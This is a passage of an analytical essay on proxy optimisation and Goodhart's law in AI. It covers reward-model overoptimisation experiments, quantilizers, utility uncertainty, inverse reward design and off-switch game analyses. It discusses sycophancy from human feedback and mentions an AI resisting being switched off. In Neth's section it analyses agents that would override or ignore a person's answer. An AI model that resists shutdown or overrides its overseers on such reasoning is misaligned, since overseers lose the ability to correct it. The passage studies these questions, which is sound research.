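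Neth calls his version of this strategy "chill optimization". People construct the best proxy they can, maximise it until true utility starts to fall, then stop and look for a better one. They only need to know whether things are getting better or worse, which takes much less information than working out which feature matters most at each moment. But they have no guarantee of reaching the best state, or even of ending up better off than when they started.

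### Experiments with reward models

Some of the first careful measurements of when to stop optimising a proxy come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which reports an OpenAI experiment with models of the GPT-3 generation. Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers replaced them with the outputs of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used its comparisons of pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score for its answers.

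They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. The researchers measured how far each method had moved the model's outputs from the original ones by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the gold score *R* followed these curves:

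Best-of-*n*: R = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: R = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Both curves rise and then fall. A larger α makes the early gains bigger, and a larger β brings the decline sooner. Under the best-of-*n* formula, the score peaks when *d* is α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The decline can still take a lot of sampling, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*. If the peak came at the best of 30 answers, the whole gain would be gone by about the best of 46,000. In reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance at which the score peaks.

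Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher and at a greater divergence. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a penalty for divergence had much the same effect as stopping early and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence.

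Later experiments found similar limits with newer models and methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the right stopping point depends on the amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score a proxy could reach grew roughly with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to √(log *M*), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%. In their theoretical model,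 the divergence worth allowing grows with log *M*, so the same increase in data roughly doubles it.

The proxies in these experiments with gold models were imperfect because they were small or had limited data, but each comparison still reflected everything that affected the gold model's score. Neth's dilemma concerns features that the proxy leaves out. If people's comparisons reflect only *x*, collecting more of them won't provide any information about *y*. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up doesn't capture the gap between what people choose and what they really want. They also warn that their curves may not hold for systems capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

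### A stopping rule without the true score

Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had the gold score, but a developer who could calculate true utility wouldn't need a proxy. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) therefore looked for a way to stop optimising the proxy before true utility starts to fall, without having to measure true utility.

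They first trained simulated agents in small artificial environments, such as grids with rewards in different squares. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. They explain this geometrically, representing each policy as a point and each reward function as a direction, and measuring how much the proxy differs from true reward by the angle between their directions. An agent that follows the proxy eventually reaches the edge of what is possible and has to turn. If it turns too far, true reward starts to fall.

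The stopping rule needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy's direction and true utility's direction. In the running example, the proxy points along the *x* axis and true utility points diagonally, so the angle is 45°. A small move raises true utility if it is less than 90° from true utility's direction. So someone who knows only that the two directions are at most 45° apart can be sure that a move helps if it is less than 45° from the proxy's direction.

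Spending the spare units on *x* moves them exactly in the proxy's direction. At (3.58, 3), the first trade of *y* for *x* is about 56° away from that direction, so they stop there, as the rule requires. This is the best point on the route, and they found it without measuring true utility.

The result is less good if they underestimate the angle:

| Assumed limit on the angle | Where they stop | True utility |
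|---|---|---|
| 45° (correct) | (3.58, 3) | 6.58 |
| 30° | (3.66, 2.87) | 6.54 |
| 10° | (4.09, 1.58) | 5.67 |

Overestimating the angle can make someone stop optimising the proxy while there is still something to gain, and at 90° the rule prevents them from starting at all. A single angle is much easier to estimate than a whole utility function, but someone who has never thought of *y* has no basis for estimating the angle.

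### Quantilizers

A system can choose at random from several high-scoring options instead of stopping a search early. Jessica Taylor proposed such a design, called a *quantilizer*, while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the motivating example is a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a trusted range of actions, such as the trades human traders would make, each with a probability. It ranks these actions by the proxy and keeps the best fraction *q*, measured by probability. It then picks one of them at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. If *q* is 1, it imitates the traders. As *q* approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser within the trusted range.

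Let P(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the trusted range, Q(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer picks it, and H(*a*) the harm it does, which can't be negative. The kept actions have a total probability of *q*, so the quantilizer divides their probabilities by *q* to make them add up to 1. It never picks the others. For every action, then, Q(*a*) ≤ P(*a*)/*q*, and so:

Σ Q(*a*) H(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ P(*a*) H(*a*)

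The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted range. If one trusted action in a thousand is harmful and *q* is 0.1, the chance of harm is at most one in a hundred. The chance is that high only if all the harmful actions are in the top tenth. A maximiser would do harm every time if the highest-scoring action were harmful.

This bound holds even for kinds of harm that nobody has thought of. If each of 500 options has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that gives it a very high score, a maximiser almost always picks a flawed option, while a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks one about 10% of the time. Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar guarantee, because it makes any answer at most *n* times as likely as it would be in a single sample.

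A limit on KL divergence is much weaker. The divergence is an average, so a system can make one rare action far more likely and stay within the limit. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has a divergence of 2.3 from its trusted range. Another system with the same divergence could raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to about 43%.

Cross and colleagues favour designs like quantilizers over relying only on training before deployment. Their theorems about catastrophic proxies concern what happens as optimising power grows without limit, whereas a quantilizer's optimising power stays bounded.

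But the guarantee applies to only one choice at a time. Over a hundred independent choices, a 1% chance of harm each time gives a 63% chance of at least one harmful action, compared with about 10% for the trusted range. The guarantee is weaker still for plans with several steps. If a system applies the procedure separately to each of three steps, it can make a particular plan 1,000 times as likely. If one trusted plan in a thousand is harmful, the upper bound on the chance of harm is then 100%.

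The range also has to be trustworthy. A trade that is harmless when one person makes it could cause a crash if thousands of copies of a system make it at once. A comment on Forethought's newsletter describes training a quantilizer as an open problem.

### Options that are good enough

The economist Herbert Simon had described a simpler kind of restraint in the 1950s. He argued that people rarely look for the best option and instead set a standard and accept the first option that meets it, which he called *satisficing*. A department might interview candidates only until it finds one with at least ten papers.

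Satisficing removes the need to keep pushing the proxy up, but it doesn't rule out harmful options. If the standard is *x* ≥ 3.5, then (3.5, 3) meets it, with a true utility of 6.5. But (3.5, 0), with a true utility of only 3.5, also meets it, and so does the maximiser's choice, (4.25, 0). The result therefore depends on which option the search finds first. People usually start with familiar options, which tend to be fairly safe, but an AI system may search in a very different order.

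Unlike a satisficer, a quantilizer limits how likely each action is, as well as setting how well it must score. Lacking that limit is a bigger problem under uncertainty, because a system that maximises its probability of reaching even a modest target may take extreme steps to raise that probability from 99% to 99.9%.

*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* argues that quantilizers also keep too much of the original problem, because they still rank actions by a proxy utility function. It explores designs that use no utility function.

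### When a little optimisation beats none

Marklund and colleagues prove that some limited optimisation can help even when the proxy carries very little information, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". Limiting optimisation therefore need not make a proxy useless.

In the model, a system starts by choosing at random among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. It then shifts its choices towards policies with higher proxy scores, with a penalty for moving away from where it started. The theorem applies if some of the starting policies might truly be better than others. In that case, for any positive amount of information, there is a proxy that carries no more than that amount and a positive level of optimisation pressure at which the system does better on average than with no optimisation.

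The proof uses a proxy equal to true utility times a small number η, plus random noise. When optimisation pressure is close to zero, average true utility rises with pressure at a rate of η times the variance in true utility among the starting policies. For example, if two equally likely policies are worth 4 and 6, the average is 5 and the variance is 1. If η is 0.1, an optimisation pressure of 0.1 raises the average to about 5.01.

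That gain is tiny, and the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy exists, not what level of optimisation pressure is best. The noise in the proof is independent of true utility, so it doesn't systematically work against anything people value. A proxy that leaves out *y* has a different kind of error when raising *x* means lowering *y*. On the straight route from (3, 3), even the smallest amount of optimisation does harm.

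### Knowing when to stop

People who can't calculate a stopping point have to watch for signs of decline, which may come late. Suppose someone starts at (3, 3), raises *x* by 0.1 at each step, and gives up *y* only when they have to. True utility first falls when *x* reaches 3.7. If they notice at once, they stop with a true utility of 6.51. If they learn the results of each step four steps later, *x* is already 4.1 by the time they see the fall, and true utility is 5.61, lower than when they started.

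Because the turning point is hard to locate, Maier and colleagues recommend a limit with a safety margin. Developers would stop training early or restrict the size of the model. This is sensible if a mistake would be irreversible. But developers who have no idea where the turning point is can't tell how large the margin should be, and on some routes the only safe amount of optimisation is none.

Even a prompt and accurate report of decline may mislead, because something other than the proxy could be responsible. A department's research might get worse after a budget cut, even though its publication target was still helping. Neth mentions natural disasters and hostile agents as other possible causes. A new grant could just as easily hide damage the target was doing.

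A comparison group helps separate these causes. In the trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats, doctors could tell that the drugs were killing people only because similar patients had taken a placebo. A university could likewise introduce a publication target in half its departments, chosen at random. Comparison groups are much harder to find for a national economic policy or an AI system that everyone uses.

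The people monitoring the results may also come to value the proxy itself, which Nguyen calls value capture. A head of department might start counting papers as a rough sign of good research, and after some years judge a year better just because it produced more papers. This undermines any rule that relies on people noticing when things get worse.

If someone who valued *x* and *y* equally comes to value *x* four times as much as *y*, they will stop at (4, 2), where a tradeoff proxy with that weight is highest. By their original standard, this point is no better than the start. If they end up caring only about *x*, they will never see a reason to stop.

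Neth uses proxy failure to explain why value capture is often bad, judging the outcome by the person's original values. If the person's true utility has changed, the outcome may be fine by their present standards. But it is hard to accept that nothing has gone wrong if they changed only because *x* was easier to count, and the result would have dismayed them at the start. The department could protect itself by having outside readers who don't know its publication count judge a sample of its papers every year.

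AI developers have a similar problem when they rely on users to judge whether a system is getting worse. Neth notes that language models trained on human feedback become sycophantic because users like sycophancy. Users' ratings may then keep rising while the answers get worse.

Even someone who notices the decline may be unable to act on it. Laws or institutional rules can require an agency to keep pursuing a target, and an AI system might resist being switched off.

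### The good outcomes given up

All these limits also prevent some improvements. In the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, true reward never fell in about four-fifths of the runs, so stopping those runs early could not have helped and might have prevented gains. In the running example, stopping at (3.58, 3) gives up very little true utility. But someone who starts at (2, 2), raises only *x* and stops at (3, 2) gets a true utility of 5, when continuing to (4, 2) would have given them 6.

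With a quantilizer, the cost depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose the proxy scores in the trusted range follow a normal distribution, and one action in a thousand is harmful:

| Fraction kept (*q*) | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Highest possible chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 100% |

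Narrowing the selection from the top tenth to the top hundredth raises the average score by about half but makes the bound on harm ten times as high. When scores are distributed this way, most of the benefit comes from mild selection, such as a department hiring at random from the top tenth of its applicants, and strong selection is rarely worth the risk.

Restraint sacrifices much more value when a few rare options are far better than the rest. The limit of 1/*q* applies to good actions as well as harmful ones. If one plan in a million within the trusted range would cure a disease, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks such a plan at most once in 100,000 tries. Marklund and colleagues describe the great promise of highly capable AI as doing things that people don't know how to do, and a range of actions based on what people already do may not contain the cure. Developers who want the cure would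 have to lower *q* or widen the range, and either change would weaken the guarantee that made the system safe.

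## Treating true utility as unknown and learning it

A system that is unsure what people value has a reason not to sacrifice everything for one narrow goal. This suggests a reply to Neth's dilemma that doesn't require anyone to write down a broad utility function. Designers give the system several candidates for true utility, each with a probability, and let it learn which is right, treating the proxy as evidence about true utility rather than as a replacement for it.

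### Averaging the candidates

The simplest way to use these probabilities is to maximise the average of the candidates, weighted by how probable each one is. In the running example, suppose a decision-maker thinks it equally likely that only *x* matters and that *x* and *y* matter equally. The average is:

0.5 × *x* + 0.5 × (*x* + *y*) = *x* + 0.5*y*

Maximising this leads to (3.74, 2.74). If both features matter, that state is worth 6.47, compared with 4.25 for maximising *x* alone. If only *x* matters, the decision-maker has given up 0.51 with no gain. Even a 10% chance that *y* matters raises the value when both matter to 5.05. But if the chance is below about 5%, maximising the average drives *y* to 0, just as maximising *x* alone would.

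The average is a fixed function, in this case a tradeoff proxy that counts *x* double. A system that can't learn more about true utility therefore behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average. Averaging helps only because one of the candidates includes *y*. A department could, for example, assign probabilities to twenty different ways of counting papers and still give no weight to originality.

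The candidates also need a common scale, which their probabilities don't determine. Utility numbers have no natural unit, so 10*x* describes the same preferences as *x*. But if the decision-maker writes the first candidate as 10*x*, the average becomes 5.5*x* + 0.5*y*, and maximising it leads to (4.20, 0.74), worth only 4.93.

### Armstrong and Demski

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has argued that expected utility maximisation can work well if the utility function reflects everything we know, including our uncertainty. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, he imagines an agent with a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 variables, each with diminishing returns. The agent knows five variables that people care about. It also knows that people care about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100.

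If the agent maximises the average of the five known variables, it spends 200 on each and nothing on the rest. If it maximises the expected average of all 105 variables that people care about, it also spends something on the others, though less, because each has only a one-in-ten chance of mattering. It still neglects a few "stiff" variables that cost 40 times as much to raise.

Armstrong thinks this is a mistake because human value is fragile, and losing one important thing can ruin an outcome. So he replaces the average with the minimum of the 105 variables. Once there are 40 stiff variables, there is about a 99% chance that people care about at least one of them, and the agent has to raise them all.

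The same change helps in the running example. If the second candidate is the lower of *x* and *y* instead of their sum, equal probabilities lead to the best state, (3.32, 3.32), even though true utility isn't the lower of the two.

Armstrong acknowledges that he gave the agent the list of 1,000 variables, and that people might want some of them to be low. Not knowing which variables should be low can cancel all the benefit of uncertainty. If *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* are equally likely to be the true utility, their average is *x*, and the agent drives *y* to 0. In *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), Armstrong argues that simply knowing that Goodhart's law applies can break this tie.

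Suppose true utility is *x* + *ky*, and the agent thinks *k* is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. The average *k* is 0, so the agent maximises *x*, which would lead to (4.25, 0). Someone then tells it that this would be worse than the starting state, (3, 3), so *k* must be above about 0.42. The average of the remaining values is 0.71, and maximising *x* + 0.71*y* leads to (3.55, 3.05). If *k* is really 1, that state is worth 6.60, very close to the best possible 6.64.

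That is a lot to gain from one piece of information, and Neth assumes nearly the same information in Actual Balance, which requires the starting state to be better than any state without *y*. So people who have good reason to fear a proxy may also know something that would improve it. But the calculation assumes that there is only one unmentioned feature and that the agent already knows about it. A commenter on Armstrong's post objects that when true utility could be almost any function, an agent that learns one extreme policy is harmful still knows little about the others. It could find a different policy that scores nearly as well on the proxy and does just as much damage.

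Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, gives a more general reply in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He asks why an average of several slightly wrong utility functions would be safe to maximise if a single slightly wrong one is dangerous. The average may be closer to the truth and so withstand more optimisation pressure, but he expects it to break down eventually.

He also argues that averaging gives a system only a weak incentive to hedge. An example from a discussion of the post is an agent that thinks people want either paperclips or staples, with equal probability. Suppose its wire could make 100 paperclips or 101 staples. Splitting the wire evenly gives an expected utility of 50.25, while making only staples gives 50.5, so the agent makes no paperclips, despite a 50% chance that they are the only thing people want.

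Demski points out that, in the worst case, the true utility function needs a probability above one half to be guaranteed any influence on the decision. Suppose each candidate function's scores run from 0 to 1 and the true function has a probability of 0.4. An option that scores 0 on the true function can still average 0.6 if it scores 1 on all the others. The option that scores highest on the true function might average only 0.4.

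Armstrong replied that this happens only if true utility is roughly linear in resources. If people lose a great deal when any one important thing runs out, the average will rarely favour letting that happen. The running example supports him, since each further unit of *x* means giving up more *y* than the last, and the agent keeps some *y*. But designers have to know that true utility has this shape and build it into the candidate utility functions.

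Demski's deeper worry is that the true utility function may not be among the candidates, or may not exist. The usual guarantees for learning from evidence hold only if one of the hypotheses is correct. Otherwise, a system's beliefs may keep swinging back and forth however much evidence it gets. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why this condition is hard to meet for beliefs about the world. An agent is smaller than the environment it is part of, so it can't hold a fully accurate model of that environment.

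Past errors can teach a system to correct its estimates, but they are least informative about extreme options, which it has rarely or never tried. *AISC team report* (2023), by participants in the research programme AI Safety Camp, similarly argues that ideal beliefs about true utility would avoid Goodhart's law as far as anyone's knowledge allowed, but that the best-looking actions usually lie where designers have little data. A system therefore has to rely on its initial probabilities where they are least tested.

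Armstrong and Demski agree that adding knowledge about uncertainty reduces the harm, but they disagree about whether doing so can eliminate it. I think Demski's argument is stronger, because Armstrong's examples start with a list of candidate utility functions, and nobody has such a list.

### Reading an objective in context

Designers can get better candidates for the true utility function by considering why someone chose a particular proxy. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests it on maps with only grass and dirt, so her reward function doesn't mention lava. A robot that maximizes this function as written may later drive into lava.

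The researchers treat the stated reward function as evidence about what the engineer wanted in the situations she had in mind. They assume that she is more likely to choose a proxy the better it works in her test environment:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward in the test environment)

The average is over what the robot does on the test maps when it follows the proxy, and β measures how good the engineer is at designing rewards. Since the test maps contained no lava, a true reward function that penalises lava explains her choice of proxy just as well as one that ignores it. The robot should therefore be unsure about lava but fairly sure about grass.

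In the running example, suppose a designer wrote "maximise *x*" while comparing options that all had *y* = 3. Both *x* and *x* + *y* rank those options identically, so the instruction is no evidence that *y* doesn't matter.

Averaging over the robot's beliefs would turn them back into a single function, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have it choose the route that does best under the worst plausible reward function. This requires a reference point. In the running example, the lower of *x* and *x* + *y* is always *x*, so a planner that compares raw scores goes to (4.25, 0). If it compares *gains* from (3, 3), it maximises the lower of *x* − 3 and *x* + *y* − 6. It then goes to (3.58, 3), worth 6.58, because trading away any *y* would reduce the gain under the second function.

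In simulations, the test maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the later maps were 5% lava. With the method, the robot reliably avoided lava when it could identify each kind of terrain. The method also helped when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square. It did worse when the designer based the reward on a classifier that could recognise only dirt, grass and targets. This made the inference harder, because the robot had to find a reward function that matched behaviour planned on the classifier's labels and also work out how uncertain to be about it.

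A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. The researchers suggest that it should ask its designer in such cases. They also warn that we can't expect the method to work unless the possibilities include a good approximation to the true reward function. The robot can be cautious about lava without having a name for it, but only if lava changes something the robot can detect.

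### Why an uncertain agent might accept being switched off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) asks when an AI agent would let a person stop it. The agent wants to maximise the person's utility but isn't sure how good the action it is considering would be. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Switching off has a utility of 0.

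Stuart Russell gives the example of an assistant deciding whether to book its user an expensive hotel. By the assistant's estimate, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking has an expected utility of 10. If it asks, there is a 60% chance that the user approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking without asking, because it avoids bookings the user would have disliked.

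The researchers prove that if the person always makes the right choice, asking is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. The agent accepts being switched off because the person's decision is evidence that the action would have been a mistake.

This could help where averaging fails, because the agent doesn't need a list of everything people value. It only has to be unsure about the action it is considering. Suppose a department's AI system proposes publishing many variations of one article. Its candidate utility functions might all leave out originality, but if it allows some chance that the plan is bad, it has a reason to ask. Someone who cares about originality can then say no. The department needs a person who can recognise a bad plan, but recognising one is easier than writing down what makes every possible plan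 good or bad.

However, an agent whose candidates all depend on *x* alone will be certain that a plan to raise *x* is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that such an agent has no reason to ask a person who sometimes makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly shows that when a person's judgement is sometimes wrong, asking is never the best choice for an agent with no uncertainty.

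An agent should sometimes override a person. In the 2016 paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. When the person may err, the agent has to weigh its own uncertainty against theirs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) proves that the decision depends on only five statistics, regardless of the agent's beliefs or the kind of mistakes the person makes.

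### Neth's objection

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that these results rest on assumptions that real agents may not satisfy, including that the agent always values learning. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, but his theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Agents that give extra weight to worst cases sometimes prefer to avoid information because it might mislead them. Perfect updating is also computationally intractable in general, and any physical system should allow for faults in its own reasoning.

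The other assumption is that the person's answer reveals what they want. An agent might mishear them, or they might lie or deceive themselves. Neth changes the hotel example so that the booking is worth anything from −10 to 90. If the user gives the wrong answer with probability ε, the expected utility of asking is:

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking without asking is worth 40, so the assistant should ask only if ε is below about 1.2%. The same calculation for Russell's version gives a very different threshold:

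| Possible value of the booking | Book without asking | Ask, if the answer is always right | Error rate above which asking is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

Whether the agent lets people stop it therefore depends heavily on its initial beliefs. Neth thinks these are presumably as hard to specify as a utility function, and the agent's uncertainty was supposed to avoid the need to specify one. An agent with strange beliefs might be confident in a terrible plan and treat people's objections as noise. In Russell's example, the plan stops climate change but permanently turns the sky orange.

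The agent in Neth's example still has no reason to refuse information. With an error rate of 2%, it would be willing to hear the user's answer but would refuse to be bound by it, and would book the hotel whatever the answer was.

Neth's threshold also depends on how people make mistakes. He assumes that they are as likely to err about a booking worth 90 as about one worth 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model errors as rarer when more is at stake. With their model, the assistant in Neth's example should keep asking as long as fewer than about 8% of the answers are wrong. The guarantee still fails, but less easily. The better model may depend on the decision, since people probably notice when a plan would ruin their holiday but could easily misjudge one that changes the climate.

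An agent may also have a reason to act alone when the person is perfectly rational but the two know different things. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a person wants to delete some files and knows which version of an operating system the computer has. Her AI assistant doesn't, but it knows which version the deletion code was written for. If she can't see which version the proposed code is for, she can't take that into account in her decision. In some cases, the best strategy for both is for the assistant not to ask her.

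Neth nonetheless thinks it is arguably easier to make AI systems accept being switched off than to construct the best proxy for every state. That seems right, because a designer who doesn't know what people value can still make asking more attractive to the agent by keeping its beliefs broad.

### What behaviour doesn't reveal

A system can learn people's values by asking them or by observing their behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning takes the second approach and uses someone's behaviour to infer what reward function they are trying to maximise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this inference can't work without further assumptions.

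They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns that function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. Suppose a person in the running example always chooses (3, 3) over (4.25, 0). There are several explanations:

- She values *x* + *y* and chooses well.
- She values only *x* and chooses badly.
- She wants as little of both as possible and always picks what is worse for her.
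- She values nothing and acts from habit.

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Observing more behaviour doesn't help identify the person's reward function, because this is true even if the observer can predict everything the person will do.

Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. A few extra instructions can reverse both the reward function and the planner in any explanation, so that the person wants the opposite and always fails to get it. The reversed explanation is almost as simple as the original. Some of the simplest explanations are also useless, such as "she values doing exactly what she does". Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that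 a realistic account would be longer because it would have to describe human biases in detail.

An observer therefore needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to value or what counts as a mistake. The usual assumption is that people mostly choose what is better for them and make serious mistakes less often than trivial ones. This rules out someone who always defeats her own aims, but it fails when mistakes are systematic. For example, someone who keeps putting off saving for retirement would seem not to care about old age.

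The other methods in this section make such assumptions too. Inverse reward design assumes that a designer's proxy worked well where she tested it, and the off-switch game assumes that people tend to approve of what is good for them. The theorem doesn't show that these assumptions are wrong or hard to supply. People judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions. A rule about how people make mistakes could be much shorter than a list of everything they value. But someone still has to judge which rule is right, and a system can't check that judgement by observing more behaviour.

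### Whether language models already contain a broad function

A language model learns from a vast amount of text in which people praise, blame, complain and explain what they wanted. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that this makes one part of the problem easier than researchers at MIRI had expected. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, usually gave sensible answers to ethical questions and did what users intended rather than what they literally said. Barnett predicted that people would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good or bad, and use its answers as a "human value function" about as good as an ordinary person's judgement.

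According to Barnett, MIRI's researchers reply that they never doubted that an advanced AI system would understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them. Nate Soares had long held that most of the problem is directing a powerful system at any chosen goal. Barnett accepts that this remains unsolved, but he quotes earlier MIRI writing that also treats specifying the goal as difficult. In one example, Soares uses the story in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room.

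Barnett's distinction between understanding values and providing a usable function matters for Neth's dilemma. A system that understands values but lies or stays silent is no use as a utility function. But people can use the judgements of a model that answers honestly when asked, even though nobody wrote those judgements out by hand or can read them off its parameters. If the judgements are broad enough, a function may be too complicated to write down but still usable.

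The dispute is partly about what "human values" means. Barnett means the judgements ordinary people would make if asked, while others mean what people would endorse after learning and reflecting far more than anyone has. A model could be excellent at making ordinary judgements without being able to make the more reflective ones, but a department choosing whom to hire this spring only needs the ordinary kind.

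Evidence about how well models understand values is mixed. *Value forecasting* tests whether language models can predict how Americans' answers to the General Social Survey change over time. On past surveys, the models did 2.2 times better than standard statistical forecasts. But in the cleanest test, GPT-4o tried to predict the 2024 survey, which came after its training, and the paper reports what it calls a critical failure. An older study, *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, asked a 2021 version of GPT-3 to summarise Australia's firearm policy, and the model recast it as a threat to liberty. That model had little of the training that developers now use, but the example shows how a system can reproduce one society's values when describing another's.

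### Scoring outcomes and withstanding optimisation

To use a model's understanding as an objective, developers have to turn it into scores. They often write principles or a rubric (a list of criteria) and have a language model judge outputs against them. The scores can then reflect features such as originality that no simple count could measure. For example, a department could use a model to assess what each paper adds to earlier work.

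The judge can still score only what it sees. If a report on a plan describes *x* and leaves out *y*, a judge with perfect values may approve (4.25, 0). Choosing the criteria is also a choice about values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers and finds that most never define values and rely on preferences instead. The paper also raises the concern that replacing human annotators with language-model judges could remove opportunities for people to contest the values a model learns.

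Even if a judge gives good answers, maximising its score may be a bad idea. The judge can help a committee assess the two or three plans it has drafted, but a system that searches thousands of plans for the highest score is likely to find the ones the judge gets wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the harm depends on how common extreme errors are. A model's agreement with people on ordinary questions is little evidence of how often it makes such errors.

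In experiments from 2026, training models against panels of language-model judges sometimes made the models worse at factual questions and school mathematics, where researchers could check the answers. A similar decline in moral judgement or originality would be harder to notice.

Writing better principles may not be enough. Marklund and colleagues have a theorem about how much information a safe objective needs, and they apply it to objectives that designers derive from human feedback or from a *constitution*, a written set of principles for an AI system. The theorem covers objectives that score outcomes, regardless of how the system achieves them. Marklund and colleagues contrast such objectives with *deontological* ones, which evaluate actions directly, for example by how closely a system imitates what people do. A rubric can be of either kind. "Leave the storage system in good order"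 scores an outcome, and a capable system might achieve a high score in a way nobody expected. A rule such as "Don't delete another team's files" restricts an action. Such rules can still leave something out or forbid a good solution, but a system can't make up for breaking one by producing a better result.

Language models may be more useful for suggesting what a proxy leaves out than as a function to maximise. Armstrong's method needed a list of variables that people might care about, and he had no way to produce one. A department that plans to reward publications can now ask a model what could go wrong, and the answer would very likely mention originality. The department can then assign some probability to originality mattering, or have a system ask before sacrificing any of it. A model is much less likely to suggest features that nobody has written about, or that matter only in circumstances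 nobody has faced.
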